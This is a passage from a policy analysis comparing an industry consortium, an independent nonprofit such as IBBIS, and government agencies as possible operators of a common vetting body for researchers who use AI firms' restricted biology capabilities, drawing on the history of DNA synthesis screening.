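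Capacity is what a company's equipment could produce, while market share depends on what it sells, so a firm with idle machines may have a lot of capacity but little market share. The consortium's founders supplied the 80 per cent figure themselves, and it is now 17 years old. Membership has more than quadrupled since the consortium began, but the industry has also grown rapidly, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) describes the industry's increasing global reach and its development in China. The share today could be higher or lower than 80 per cent.

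Even an accurate market-share figure would be a poor measure of safety. Someone who wants dangerous DNA needs only one provider that doesn't check, and will look for it outside the consortium. A vetting scheme for AI would have the same weakness if it covered four-fifths of the market and an equally capable model were available elsewhere without checks.

### A common standard without a common check

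The IGSC does not vet customers on its members' behalf. Its founding announcement, which founding member ATUM also posted as *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, lists measures that "each IGSC company will apply". At Elegen, one of the members, the company's own staff verify that every customer is a legitimate researcher, according to its *Biosecurity Screening*. Besides the protocol, members mainly share a database of regulated pathogen sequences, described in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, a 2019 article by Twist staff. A virologist who buys from both Twist and Ansa Biotechnologies, another member, is therefore checked twice under the same rules.

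The IGSC is thus a precedent for a shared standard, not for a clearinghouse, which would check the virologist once and tell both companies the result. People in the field have long wanted a clearinghouse. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed one that would investigate worrying orders and look for related orders at other companies, with exemptions for users who already had approval. In 2010 some commenters asked HHS for a list of approved customers. According to Epstein and colleagues, HHS refused because companies would have to share their customer lists and the approved list would need updating too often. When HHS consulted again in 2020, respondents again asked for pre-screening and lists of approved and banned customers, and suggested that the government might maintain the lists. Some wanted software that would let companies look up approved customers automatically.

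HHS's objection about frequent updates is much weaker now, because an AI firm can query a central register each time someone logs in. The objection about customer lists is harder to answer, since OpenAI would not want Anthropic to learn which drug companies use its models. The operator could keep the files itself and tell a firm only whether a particular approval is still valid. The operator would still see which firm had asked, though cryptography might hide that too. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, already compares encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences.

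The table compares who does each vetting job under the protocol with what a consortium would need to serve as a common vetting body.

| Job | Under the IGSC protocol | What a vetting consortium would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prove identity, confirm affiliation | Each provider, for its own customers | Central staff who check once and keep the file |
| Judge purpose | Each provider, for controlled sequences | Reviewers who can assess a research plan |
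| Decide | Each provider | An approval that every member can look up |
| Hear appeals | Each provider, if it chooses | A panel separate from the first reviewers |
| Renew or withdraw | Each provider | Expiry dates, and prompt notice to all members when an approval ends |

Allowing appeals would require the biggest change of attitude. In 2010 HHS also turned down a request for an appeals process, reasoning that companies already reserve the right to refuse orders for many reasons. Having no appeals process is tolerable while a refused customer can try another provider, but a common vetting body would remove that option.

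### What outside testing found

According to Epstein and colleagues, a January 2026 study in *Nature Communications* by Edison, Toner and Esvelt found that nearly all the DNA providers they tested, including IGSC members, were willing to fill orders that raised a serious biosecurity concern. The IGSC called the study misleading, saying its members had screened the orders correctly and knew they were dealing with a reputable institution.

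The reply does little to support the case for self-policing. If the members followed the protocol, it either has a gap or lets providers rely too heavily on a customer's reputation. If they didn't follow it, the consortium failed to notice. Either way, outsiders exposed the problem, which is unsurprising when members face no required test after joining. An AI consortium would miss the same kinds of failures unless outsiders could submit false applications and publish the results.

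The IGSC had already begun work on its own tests. In mid-2024 one of its working groups published a plan for a common set of test sequences, and later that year the group became a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. By June 2026 the consortium had issued neither test sets nor standards. It partly blamed governments, which had not made clear which sequences companies should flag. *Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024), which drew on interviews with 18 companies, found that providers treat every purchase as potentially dangerous until the checks are complete. But the sensitivity of their screening and the way they monitored it varied, which the paper attributed to a lack of standardised oversight.

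### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The three firms whose biology programmes matter most here are therefore already members, Google DeepMind through its parent company. According to Longterm Wiki, the Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, which usually rely on members' fees for funding.

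The Frontier Model Forum has no evident mandate to vet users. Its website lists two initiatives, a fund for AI safety research and an information-sharing scheme, along with workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, the security of AI systems and firms' safety frameworks. According to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, the biology group draws on biosecurity specialists at the member firms and on outside virologists, microbiologists and experts in pandemic preparedness. These people are well suited to writing a vetting standard, but it is unclear whether any of them would want to spend their days reading ethics approvals and checking employment records.

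The information-sharing scheme comes closest to what a common vetting body would need. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers information about flaws in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats (including potential attackers), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says the system is operating and covers chemical and biological threats.

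If Anthropic catches a user trying to get its models' help with a weapon, it can warn OpenAI through the Forum, because a potential attacker counts as a threat. But if Anthropic spends a month verifying a virologist's identity, none of the three categories covers the result, and OpenAI will have to verify her itself. The agreement could support the shared exclusion list that Feldman and colleagues proposed. A shared list of approved researchers would need a new agreement, and the firms would have to settle who was liable for a mistaken approval.

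### What a consortium would do well

The firms know their own models and see how people use them, so a consortium could adjust its checks faster than an outsider who had to request that information. But it would have to hire staff with other experience to confirm that a small foreign institute is real or that a grant supports the work an applicant describes. It might find them at DNA providers, which have checked customers for many years. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), the first recommendations for validating customers came from the IGSC in 2009 and HHS in 2010.

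Industry can also change its rules faster than government, at least in this field. The IGSC announced its protocol eleven months before HHS finished its first guidance in 2010. It updated the protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024, whereas HHS took 13 years to replace its guidance. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, credits the industry with laying the groundwork for screening and fixing gaps quickly. In October 2025, for instance, a team that included staff from Microsoft, IDT and Twist showed that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening tools. The team also helped to write a patch, and in a second attempt the tools flagged 97 per cent of the malicious orders.

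AI firms have sometimes been slower. The Frontier Model Forum had a mandate to set up information-sharing from its launch in July 2023, but its members did not sign an agreement until 20 months later. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member firms had spent the previous year defining the agreement's scope. An agreement to honour one another's approvals would probably take longer, because it would affect each firm's customers and legal liability.

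The strongest argument for a consortium may be that its members adopt rules they have written themselves. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that DNA companies were widely following the HHS guidance although it was voluntary. But a firm that follows a common standard still makes its own decision about each customer, and a consortium that ran a common vetting body would be asking its members to give that decision up.

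### Firms that stay outside

A consortium cannot bind a company that does not join. Screening DNA orders costs money, and IFP warns that it takes up a growing share of costs as DNA becomes cheaper, so a provider that skips screening can undercut those that do it. An AI company would face a similar temptation. If OpenAI and Anthropic made biologists wait two weeks for approval, a competitor could offer comparable help immediately and advertise that it has no wait.

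Buyers can put some pressure on companies outside a consortium. A 2022 California law requires one of the state's university systems to adopt guidance on buying DNA from providers that have safeguards, and to consider using the IGSC's criteria. But university purchasing rules don't stop a customer who wants to avoid checks from buying elsewhere. AI consortia are in a better position for now, because only a few companies offer the most capable models. A small membership could cover most of the capabilities that need protection, until an outsider caught up or somebody released the weights of a comparable model.

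Leaders of both industries have recently asked for more than voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped to organise. Executives of Twist and Ansa also signed, and Diggans signed as the IGSC's chair. The signatories want Congress to require DNA providers and makers of synthesis machines to check sequences, verify customers and keep records. A bill before the Senate would impose much of this.

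The signatories credit the IGSC with developing safeguards and write that "many of the largest and most responsible providers" already screen and record orders. They never state that the voluntary system has failed, but Quartz (2026) reported that they consider voluntary compliance insufficient. That is a fair inference, since they would otherwise have little reason to ask for a law. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, written for The Scientist by a signatory from a synthesis company, argues more bluntly that even a regulation amounts to voluntary guidance if it has no audits or consequences. *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security*, from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US advisory body, more cautiously describes reliance on voluntary guidance as possibly inadequate.

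The companies also have a commercial interest in a mandate. Those that screen already pay for it, and AEI argues that a legal requirement would make their competitors pay too. The request can still be sincere, and it fits the history, since the companies that formed the 2006 consortium wanted well-designed regulation from the start. However, the AI executives who signed the letter asked for a law that would bind companies selling DNA, and they proposed nothing about who may use the biological capabilities of their own models.

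### Weak sanctions and conflicts of interest

Expulsion is normally the heaviest penalty a voluntary association can impose. It is a mild one for a DNA provider, which can keep selling without screening as long as it obeys the separate laws on controlled pathogens and exports. A consortium that ran a common vetting body would have somewhat more leverage, because an expelled AI firm would lose access to the register of approvals and have to vet its own users again. But the consortium would also lose that firm's money and users. OpenAI and Google would each know that a common vetting body needed their membership. A joint decision to exclude a firm could also raise competition-law questions about group refusals to deal.

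The members' interests would also affect decisions about researchers. Members would have the strongest commercial reason to want lax vetting when the applicant is a large drug company, but they may have a reason to delay other applicants. A biologist at a start-up that trains its own biological models, for example, could be both a customer and a competitor of the firms that control the operator, and her application would describe unpublished work. The fear that the consortium might misuse that information could be enough to keep her from applying, even if it never did.

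Supporters of a consortium can answer most of these objections by changing the design. They could put the vetting staff in a separate company, give outsiders a majority on its board, hire independent auditors and let member firms see only whether an approval is valid. Each change would make the decisions more trustworthy and give the AI firms less control over them. With all four, the consortium would be close to an independent nonprofit funded by industry, in which the firms helped write the standard but people who did not answer to them decided who got access.

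## An independent nonprofit as operator

One nonprofit already decides which scientists may see dangerous biological information. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, controls access to the restricted data and software from a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025. In that study, mentioned above, AI-designed proteins got past some DNA screening tools. The IBBIS scheme covers only this study, so it is much smaller than a common vetting body for several AI firms would be. But it does several of the same jobs, and its short history gives some idea of what an independent operator could manage alone.

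### How the scheme began

*Science* rejected the first manuscript because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The authors had left out details on purpose, to avoid helping an attacker. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, then proposed that a committee review every request for the sensitive material, indefinitely. IBBIS agreed to run the arrangement, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to fund the work permanently. Horvitz wrote in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) that, to his knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed this kind of tiered access before.

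Agreeing on the scheme took much longer than fixing the weakness. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft said on the Microsoft Research podcast *Ideas* (2025) that the main screening platforms had a patch within a week or two and that the team had written a paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to two years working out what to publish and how. Some of the experts and officials they consulted wanted everything published so that others could build defences, while some wanted nothing shared.

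Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and a co-author of the study, said on the podcast that the team decided what to publish by asking, for each item, what somebody might do with it and whether publication would change the risk, given what was already public. As a result, the *Science* paper included much that they had held back from a December 2024 preprint. A standard-setter for AI models would have to ask the same questions about each new capability, but it could not take 18 months to answer them, because the firms release new models every few months.

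### Who gets in

A researcher who wants the restricted material applies to IBBIS and states her identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material falls into three tiers of increasing concern: some of the study's data, the same data combined with test results, and the software.

IBBIS modelled its checks on how DNA companies screen customers. Applicants need a reason for wanting the material and either a tie to a recognisable institution or a good explanation of why they currently have none. Alexanian said these requirements should not be hard to meet. IBBIS assumes that most applicants should get access and looks for specific grounds to refuse. It is unclear exactly how the checks differ between tiers. Approved applicants sign a usage agreement, which includes a promise not to disclose the material.

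IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of its reasons and invites them to reply if they think those reasons are wrong. IBBIS considers the reply itself, so there is no independent appeal. OpenAI lets rejected GPT-Rosalind applicants ask about the decision but does not promise to give reasons.

Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have applied, how many were accepted or how long they waited. The waiting time at Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, may be some guide. Biohub vets people itself before letting them use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform of biology models, and its *Request for Research Access* says that a review may take up to 30 days. A 30-day wait would be tolerable for a two-year project but far too slow in an outbreak.

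IBBIS controls the files, which gives it a great advantage over a common vetting body. If it refuses a virologist, she does not get the files. A common vetting body would hold no models, so OpenAI could still admit her through its own programme unless the company had promised not to. But IBBIS is less able to correct a mistake. Once it has handed over a copy, it can only hold the recipient to the terms she signed, whereas an AI firm that hosts a model can shut a user out within minutes of hearing from the operator.

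### The burden on a small organisation

Carter and Butchello's case studies for NTI include an unnamed "small, international organization" with data and a tool from a study of DNA screening. The description fits IBBIS so well that they may be the same organisation, so it would be unwise to count them as separate examples. The organisation was still planning its scheme when Carter and Butchello spoke to it. It intended to base each tier of access on whether it had verified the user's identity, found some link to the life sciences and heard a reasonable explanation.

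The organisation had already spent a lot of staff time and expected each new user to take more. It also expected legal fees for drafting data use agreements and dealing with export controls, the laws that restrict what may go to foreigners. These laws can cover technical data and software as well as physical goods, so emailing a file to a scientist abroad may require a licence. The organisation had no template for the agreements, no established guidance on which checks suit which level of risk, and no efficient tools for verifying people.

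A common vetting body would avoid some of this. It would not send anyone dangerous files, so the AI firms would probably do most of the export-control work. It could also draft one agreement for all applicants, whereas each small organisation now pays a lawyer to write a similar one. It would still need time to vet each applicant.

Suppose an application takes three hours to review, including a call to the applicant's institute, and a reviewer works 1,650 hours a year. Five hundred applications would then occupy one reviewer for most of a year. Anthropic has offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, and reviewing that many applications would require about 18 people. IBBIS has roughly ten staff for all its work, according to Longterm Wiki.

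Size seems to matter more here than nonprofit status. Another of Carter and Butchello's cases is a small foundation that shares biological datasets with partners, who request access by email and receive a password. It has mostly dealt with people it already knew, so it has never felt the need for formal checks, and its system would do little to help a stranger with a good project. The American national laboratories in the study, by contrast, were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and staff to run managed access. A nonprofit with a comparable budget could hire the same kinds of people.

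### IBBIS's other work

NTI launched IBBIS in February 2024 as an independent organisation headquartered in Geneva. It said it did so because governments had not been able to provide adequate oversight of bioscience (NTI, 2024). According to Longterm Wiki, IBBIS is a Swiss nonprofit foundation that was registered in June 2024 and started with a $3 million grant from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

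IBBIS's original task was to maintain the Common Mechanism, a software tool for screening DNA orders. In 2020, a working group that NTI organised with the World Economic Forum called for a free screening tool that DNA companies anywhere could use, and for an international body to maintain it. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes how a consortium of experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America guided the tool's design until 2023. IBBIS then became the permanent home of both the consortium and the tool.

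IBBIS also works on standards. Longterm Wiki credits it with helping to implement ISO 20688-2, an international standard for companies that make synthetic genes, and with campaigning over the EU's planned Biotech Act. In August 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, began monthly tests of DNA screening, and it has research agreements with IBBIS, SecureDNA and the nonprofit MITRE for this work. Devex's *New firm to fight biosecurity threats* reported at the launch that IBBIS planned to work with governments, intergovernmental bodies and companies.

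This experience would be useful to an operator, since IBBIS already knows the companies and officials who would have to agree on a vetting standard. But if IBBIS helped to write the standard, ran the checks under it and campaigned for laws requiring them, it would have a stake in finding that its own system worked. It could avoid the most serious conflict of interest by giving up its vote on the standard and letting an outside auditor choose which files to inspect.

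### SecureDNA checks sequences

SecureDNA, the free screening system mentioned earlier, is the other well-known nonprofit effort in the field. Epstein and colleagues date it to 2019 and describe its aims as full automation and fewer false alarms. The system checks whether an ordered sequence resembles something dangerous, but the DNA company still has to find out whether the customer should have it. A common vetting body would instead approve the researcher and leave the AI firm to screen what the researcher did with the model.

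SecureDNA's encryption also reduces how much anyone has to trust the people who run it. A biotech company need not worry that a board member will read its unpublished designs. A vetting operator cannot offer the same protection, because its reviewers have to read a research plan to judge whether it makes sense, and use a passport or a video call to confirm who wrote it. The operator could hide most of this information from the AI firms but not from its own staff, so the choice of people to govern it matters far more than it does at SecureDNA.

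*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the paper on SecureDNA's design, argues that some governments have held back from regulating DNA synthesis for fear of handicapping their own companies, and that free, automated screening could persuade them to regulate it and clarify who is liable for misuse. A free common check might similarly make it easier for a government to require AI firms to vet biologists. But the vetting would need people as well as software, so somebody would have to keep paying for it.

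### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, has far more backing than IBBIS. It will also be an independent nonprofit, but its mission, according to the announcement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, is to use frontier AI to strengthen biosecurity. Its announced tasks do not include vetting researchers.

The lab could spend less than the headline £300 million on staff, because the companies' share comes as credits, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. In addition to credits, OpenAI is providing access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, and Anthropic is providing technical support. The lab can spend the credits only on the donors' own products, so it can use them to run models but not to pay reviewers' salaries.

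The lab would have a conflict of interest as operator, because it will be a major user of restricted models. It would be deciding who else could work with the same tools as its own scientists, while OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it was guarding, supplied much of what it needed to operate. Someone may still propose it, because it will have public money, scientific staff and close ties to government agencies that know a good deal about biological threats, including the UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A separate company with its own board and budget would reduce the conflict, but the lab would then contribute little except its name and contacts.

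### Who appoints the board and who can stop the money

A nonprofit operator's independence depends largely on who appoints its board. A board normally hires the director, approves the budget and can change the rules that staff apply, so the people who choose its members have a great deal of influence over who gets vetted and how. The British announcement says the lab will have an advisory committee of scientists, with details to follow, but doesn't say who will appoint its board. The committee's advice would not make up for a board that could not refuse a minister or a donor.

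NTI announced that Piers Millett would be IBBIS's first executive director. NTI sells no AI models, so AI firms have little reason to object to its influence on the new organisation. IBBIS is also a Swiss foundation, which means that it has no shareholders or members who could vote out its board and that a public authority supervises it. It is unclear how IBBIS chooses and replaces its board members, and any firm would want to know this before relying on it. A new body could set out the selection rule in its founding document and let several groups nominate members, with no group holding a majority.

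Smaller conflicts of interest can arise below the board. Alexanian helped write the Microsoft study, so a scientist who suspected that its results were wrong would have to ask IBBIS, Alexanian's employer, for the data. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, and its expert committee may be a sufficient safeguard. A common vetting body would often face the same problem, because biosecurity is a small field and its best reviewers would know many of the applicants. Reviewers would need to step aside when a friend or competitor applied.

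An endowment is the most obvious way to keep a funder from cutting off the operator's money. Microsoft says that its gift should support the sharing programme "in perpetuity", an idea Horvitz took from a long-running study of AI at Stanford whose endowment lasts as long as the university. If the terms prevent Microsoft from taking the money back, the company cannot influence whom IBBIS approves by threatening to withdraw it. But Microsoft has not disclosed the size of the endowment, and the endowment supports only one programme.

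At a spending rate of 4 per cent a year, a common vetting body that cost $2 million a year would need an endowment of $50 million before it opened. Its costs would rise with the number of applicants, but the endowment's income would not. Multi-year grants need less money at the start and can grow with the work, but a funder regains its influence whenever a grant comes up for renewal. If four funders each paid a quarter and their grants ended in different years, the operator could survive losing any one of them, though it might have to lay off some of its reviewers.

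A full endowment could keep the operator running, but AI firms could still put pressure on it because its approvals are useful only while firms act on them. If OpenAI withdrew, for example, a researcher who mainly wanted OpenAI's models would have no reason to apply.

### What a nonprofit cannot find out

A nonprofit can make the ordinary checks on identity, employment and funding as well as any other operator. In many countries, applicants can also submit a certificate of their criminal record. However, a certificate from one country may omit convictions in another, and reviewers would have to recognise forgeries of certificates issued by dozens of police forces.

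A private body has no general right to search police databases, and intelligence services do not share their suspicions with it, yet these records are the most likely to reveal a dangerous person with good credentials. For example, police might be investigating a microbiologist for threats against colleagues, but he has a genuine university post, a respectable list of papers and a sensible project. Checks by IBBIS or a consortium would probably find nothing wrong with him. The American programme for dangerous pathogens deals with this by having the Justice Department assess each person before a laboratory gives them access.

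Like any operator, the nonprofit would also depend on the AI firms to report misuse, and it could require them to do so in its contracts. A firm might still hesitate to report a valued customer, and a small nonprofit with no right to inspect the firm's logs would have trouble proving that the firm had failed to report misuse.

A nonprofit that funds research has better information about some applicants. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform whose users share a funder could accept that funding as evidence of legitimacy. They note that CEPI, a coalition that pays for vaccine development, has committed to a shared platform for its own biological AI tools. CEPI will already have read the project plans of the scientists it funds, but it would know no more than IBBIS about anyone else.

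A government might supply the missing information by checking a list of names from the operator and replying only "no objection" or "objection", without sharing the intelligence. This would catch some people whom the nonprofit would otherwise approve. But if an objection rests on a secret source, the operator can give a refused scientist little explanation and cannot judge whether the government has made a mistake or dislikes her politics. The fairest arrangement may be to tell her that a government objected and let her appeal to a court or tribunal that can see the file.

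Sending names to a government could also deter honest applicants. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists fear identifying themselves in case their research interests make them targets for intimidation or funding cuts. Such a scientist might give a full account of her work to a nonprofit in Geneva, but only if she believed the nonprofit would keep it confidential. The operator could limit this effect by sending names only when applicants request access to the most dangerous capabilities, and by telling them beforehand that it will do so.

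### Lawsuits and mistaken approvals

A rejected applicant might sue, claiming that the operator discriminated against her or damaged her career by telling companies that she was unfit to use their models. The operator might well win but still spend a year's budget on lawyers. It could reduce this risk by letting firms see only whether an approval is valid, as suggested earlier for a consortium, so that they couldn't tell a refused applicant from someone who never applied. Clear written criteria and a proper appeal would also help, because a court is more likely to respect a careful procedure than a reviewer's hunch.

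A mistaken approval could do far more damage. Suppose the operator accepts a forged employment letter, Anthropic relies on that approval to give the forger access, and he uses the model to harm people. The victims might sue Anthropic, which might try to recover the money from the operator. The outcome would depend on the contract and on whether the reviewers had followed the standard, but a nonprofit with a few million dollars could not pay for a disaster. OpenAI now requires its biology customers to cover certain claims by third parties. The same promise from the operator would be worth little, and the operator might not find an insurer willing to back it.

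The AI firms would therefore have to keep most of the liability for catastrophic misuse. This seems reasonable, since they build the models, profit from them and can monitor how people use them. The operator could carry insurance for routine errors and accept responsibility if its staff skipped a required check. Firms that bear the larger risk will want some say in how strict the checks are, which is another reason to give them votes on the standard but no role in individual decisions.

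If the operator failed anyway, its approvals should not lapse immediately. IBBIS has arranged for a trusted organisation to take over its scheme if it can no longer run it. A common vetting body would need a similar plan, in which applicants consented to the transfer of their files and firms continued to honour existing approvals for a period. The plan would matter most after a scandal, when firms might otherwise have to vet thousands of scientists again at short notice.

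A law could give a nonprofit some of what it lacks by recognising it as the operator, either by name or by setting conditions for the role. The law could let an AI firm meet a legal duty to vet users by relying on the operator's approvals. It could also allow the operator to request certain police checks and protect it from lawsuits over decisions made in good faith under the standard. The nonprofit would lose some independence, because a government that can recognise an operator can usually withdraw the recognition. The law could limit this risk by allowing withdrawal only for stated failures and after a hearing. The law would bind firms only in the country that passed it, so a nonprofit serving researchers worldwide would have to seek recognition from one government after another.

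## A government agency as operator

A government that ran a common vetting body could check police files before approving applicants, and might find, for example, that a microbiologist was under investigation for threatening his colleagues. It could also require AI firms to use the body, punish applicants who lied, and protect firms that relied on its approvals in good faith. However, some honest scientists would be afraid to apply, and the body's rules might change with the next election.

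### What a state can do that a private body cannot

The US Justice Department's checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens show that a state can vet biologists. However, the programme covers physical possession of those pathogens, not access to their genetic sequences (Judd 2026, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*).

A government operator would not get police and intelligence files automatically. A health agency can't search FBI investigative files just because a biologist has applied to use an AI model. Congress would have to authorise the search, and it could authorise the same search for people who apply to a private operator. The need for records is therefore a good reason to involve a government, but a weaker reason to let it run the vetting body.

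Record checks also catch only people who have left some trace. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and investigators later identified the sender as a microbiologist who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, according to Mint. On paper, he was the sort of applicant a vetting body would want to approve.

The power to impose duties on firms may matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic vet biologists voluntarily. A legislature could require every company whose models pass a stated level of biological capability to check its users, and could accept the common body's approval as proof that a user had been checked. The requirement would bind even a company that refused to join a consortium. An American law would apply directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all American, but it could do little about a foreign developer that published a model's weights.

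Until Congress acts, an agency can attach conditions to research money. In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal research funding to buy DNA only from providers that met its screening standards. A similar rule could require grant recipients to use only AI firms that honour the common body's approval. It would reach most universities but miss many start-ups. An estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in DNA screening and looks to Congress to close it.

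Lying to a federal agency can also be a crime, whereas lying to OpenAI is a breach of contract. The threat of prosecution should deter some people who would be willing to risk losing a subscription.

Finally, a legislature can decide who pays for a mistaken approval. A statute could protect an AI firm from liability for the vetting error if the firm had confirmed that the approval was valid. This would make firms much more willing to accept somebody else's decision. The protection should not cover a firm's failure to notice what a wrongly approved user did with the model, because a firm with that immunity would have less reason to monitor the user. Anyone the user harmed would still need compensation, and governments are often hard to sue, so the statute would probably also have to create a compensation fund.

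### Health agencies and the All of Us tiers

Three parts of the US government could plausibly host a common vetting body. One is HHS, the health department, whose National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund a lot of biology research. NIH's staff and outside reviewers regularly read research plans, so they could judge whether a virologist's project makes sense.

NIH also runs a system for deciding which researchers may see sensitive data from its All of Us Research Program, which has enrolled more than 750,000 people. According to Judd, a researcher in the programme's Registered Tier accepts standard terms online and sees aggregate data with identities removed, without any prior check of her institution. In the Controlled Tier she can work with data on individuals, but the programme first verifies her affiliation, gives her ethics training and has her sign a data use agreement. She does sensitive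 analysis in an online workbench and cannot download the data. Judd's summary is brief and written from outside NIH, and NIH's own conditions for the Registered Tier may be stricter, so anyone who wants to copy the system should start from NIH's conditions.

The All of Us workbench gives NIH much the same control as an AI firm has over a model it hosts. But the program mainly protects the privacy of the people who gave their data. The greatest risk to that privacy is probably a careless researcher. Ethics training and a signed agreement do much to reduce carelessness, but they would do little to stop someone who intended to make a weapon.

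NIH would be an awkward operator because it also decides on grants for many of the researchers it would vet. A scientist who expected her vetting file to reach the people who fund her might leave out the controversial part of her project or not apply at all. HHS may also lack the staff. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that cuts to HHS's workforce and budget have stalled important work on biosecurity policy.

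### The national laboratories and the May 2026 memo

The Energy Department's national laboratories have fewer capacity problems, and interviewees there told Carter and Butchello that the labs already had procedures for verifying collaborators and users.

Judd's memo, which the Engineering Biology Research Consortium published in May 2026, comes closest to a plan for using government agencies as operators. It concerns biological data held by federal agencies and does not propose vetting AI firms' customers, but it responds to nearly the same problem. A researcher who studies microbial diversity may have to deal with ten or more databases, each with its own credentials, timetable and approving body. Judd wants a single process for checking researchers.

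Under the plan, Congress would fund a pilot run by a coalition of national laboratories, with one in the lead. Judd suggests Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which has a large genome institute and a supercomputing centre. NIH and the Agriculture Department would contribute data at first, and the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments might add more sensitive collections later. Each agency would keep its own data and security rules behind a common interface. Judd expects this to avoid arguments over who holds the data, which would otherwise discourage agencies from joining. AI firms would want similar terms, since none will hand its models to a government laboratory in order to have biologists vetted.

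Judd proposes three levels of access. For most data, a researcher would only have to accept standard terms. For moderately sensitive data, the system would confirm that she works for an accredited research institution or a registered biotechnology firm. The riskiest data would carry extra conditions suited to the danger. For example, to get data characterising the most tightly controlled pathogens, she would need biosafety credentials from her institution and have to accept monitoring. A committee of federal agencies under the White House would write these rules, and the laboratories would operate the system.

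The plan would give a common vetting body a tested way to verify institutions, including an enrolment process for those new to the federal system. It offers less help with hard decisions about individuals, because Judd doesn't explain who would review a refusal. It is also still a proposal. On 9 September 2026, two Republican committee leaders in the House asked the Energy Department, NIH and the National Science Foundation what further powers they needed to protect biosecurity, according to Mondaq's *House Bill Seeks Information On Federal Biotechnology Research And Security* (2026). The Energy Department could use its reply to request authority to vet users of AI models.

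The laboratories have conflicts of interest too. Their scientists use advanced biological models and sometimes build them, so a laboratory could have to judge a rival's project. The Energy Department is also responsible for America's nuclear weapons, so a foreign biologist may hesitate to send it a copy of her passport and her unpublished research plans.

### The Commerce Department and the 2026 bill

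The Commerce Department has the widest range of relevant powers. Its standards agency, NIST, tests DNA screening and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. Another part of the department administers export controls that restrict who may receive certain biological materials and technologies. Export licensing is probably the closest Commerce comes to deciding whether a particular person should have a dangerous capability.

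The AI centre would be a good place to grade capabilities for all the firms, but it seems less suited to checking individual biologists. It needs the firms to be frank about their models, and they might become more guarded if the same office could refuse or expose their customers.

The most relevant legislation, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would put the U.S. Department of Commerce in charge of DNA screening. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-June, according to WTFVote's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and there is no sign that it has moved since. Cotton's office lists the Engineering Biology Research Consortium among the bill's supporters, along with Twist, IDT and other companies.

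The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a year after enactment to write regulations for companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Providers would have to "verify the identity and legitimacy of customers", but the bill doesn't define legitimacy, so the Commerce Department would have to decide which documents or references were enough. Providers could offer a faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and could skip customer checks for products that were clearly harmless.

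Commerce would audit the providers and test them with deceptive orders at random intervals. A provider that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certified status. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against an organisation. Those sums might hurt a small DNA company but would have little effect on the largest AI firms.

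Each company would still vet its own customers, as the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium do now. The bill would centralise only the detection of split orders, in which a buyer gets pieces of a dangerous sequence from several companies so that none of them sees the whole. Commerce could run that service or designate an independent organisation to run it. AI firms have a similar problem when a user spreads a suspicious project across models from several firms.

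To create a common vetting body, Congress would have to extend the U.S. Senate bill to AI firms and let them rely on a shared approval. It would also have to protect providers from liability for following the rules and give refused customers a right of appeal, neither of which the bill does.

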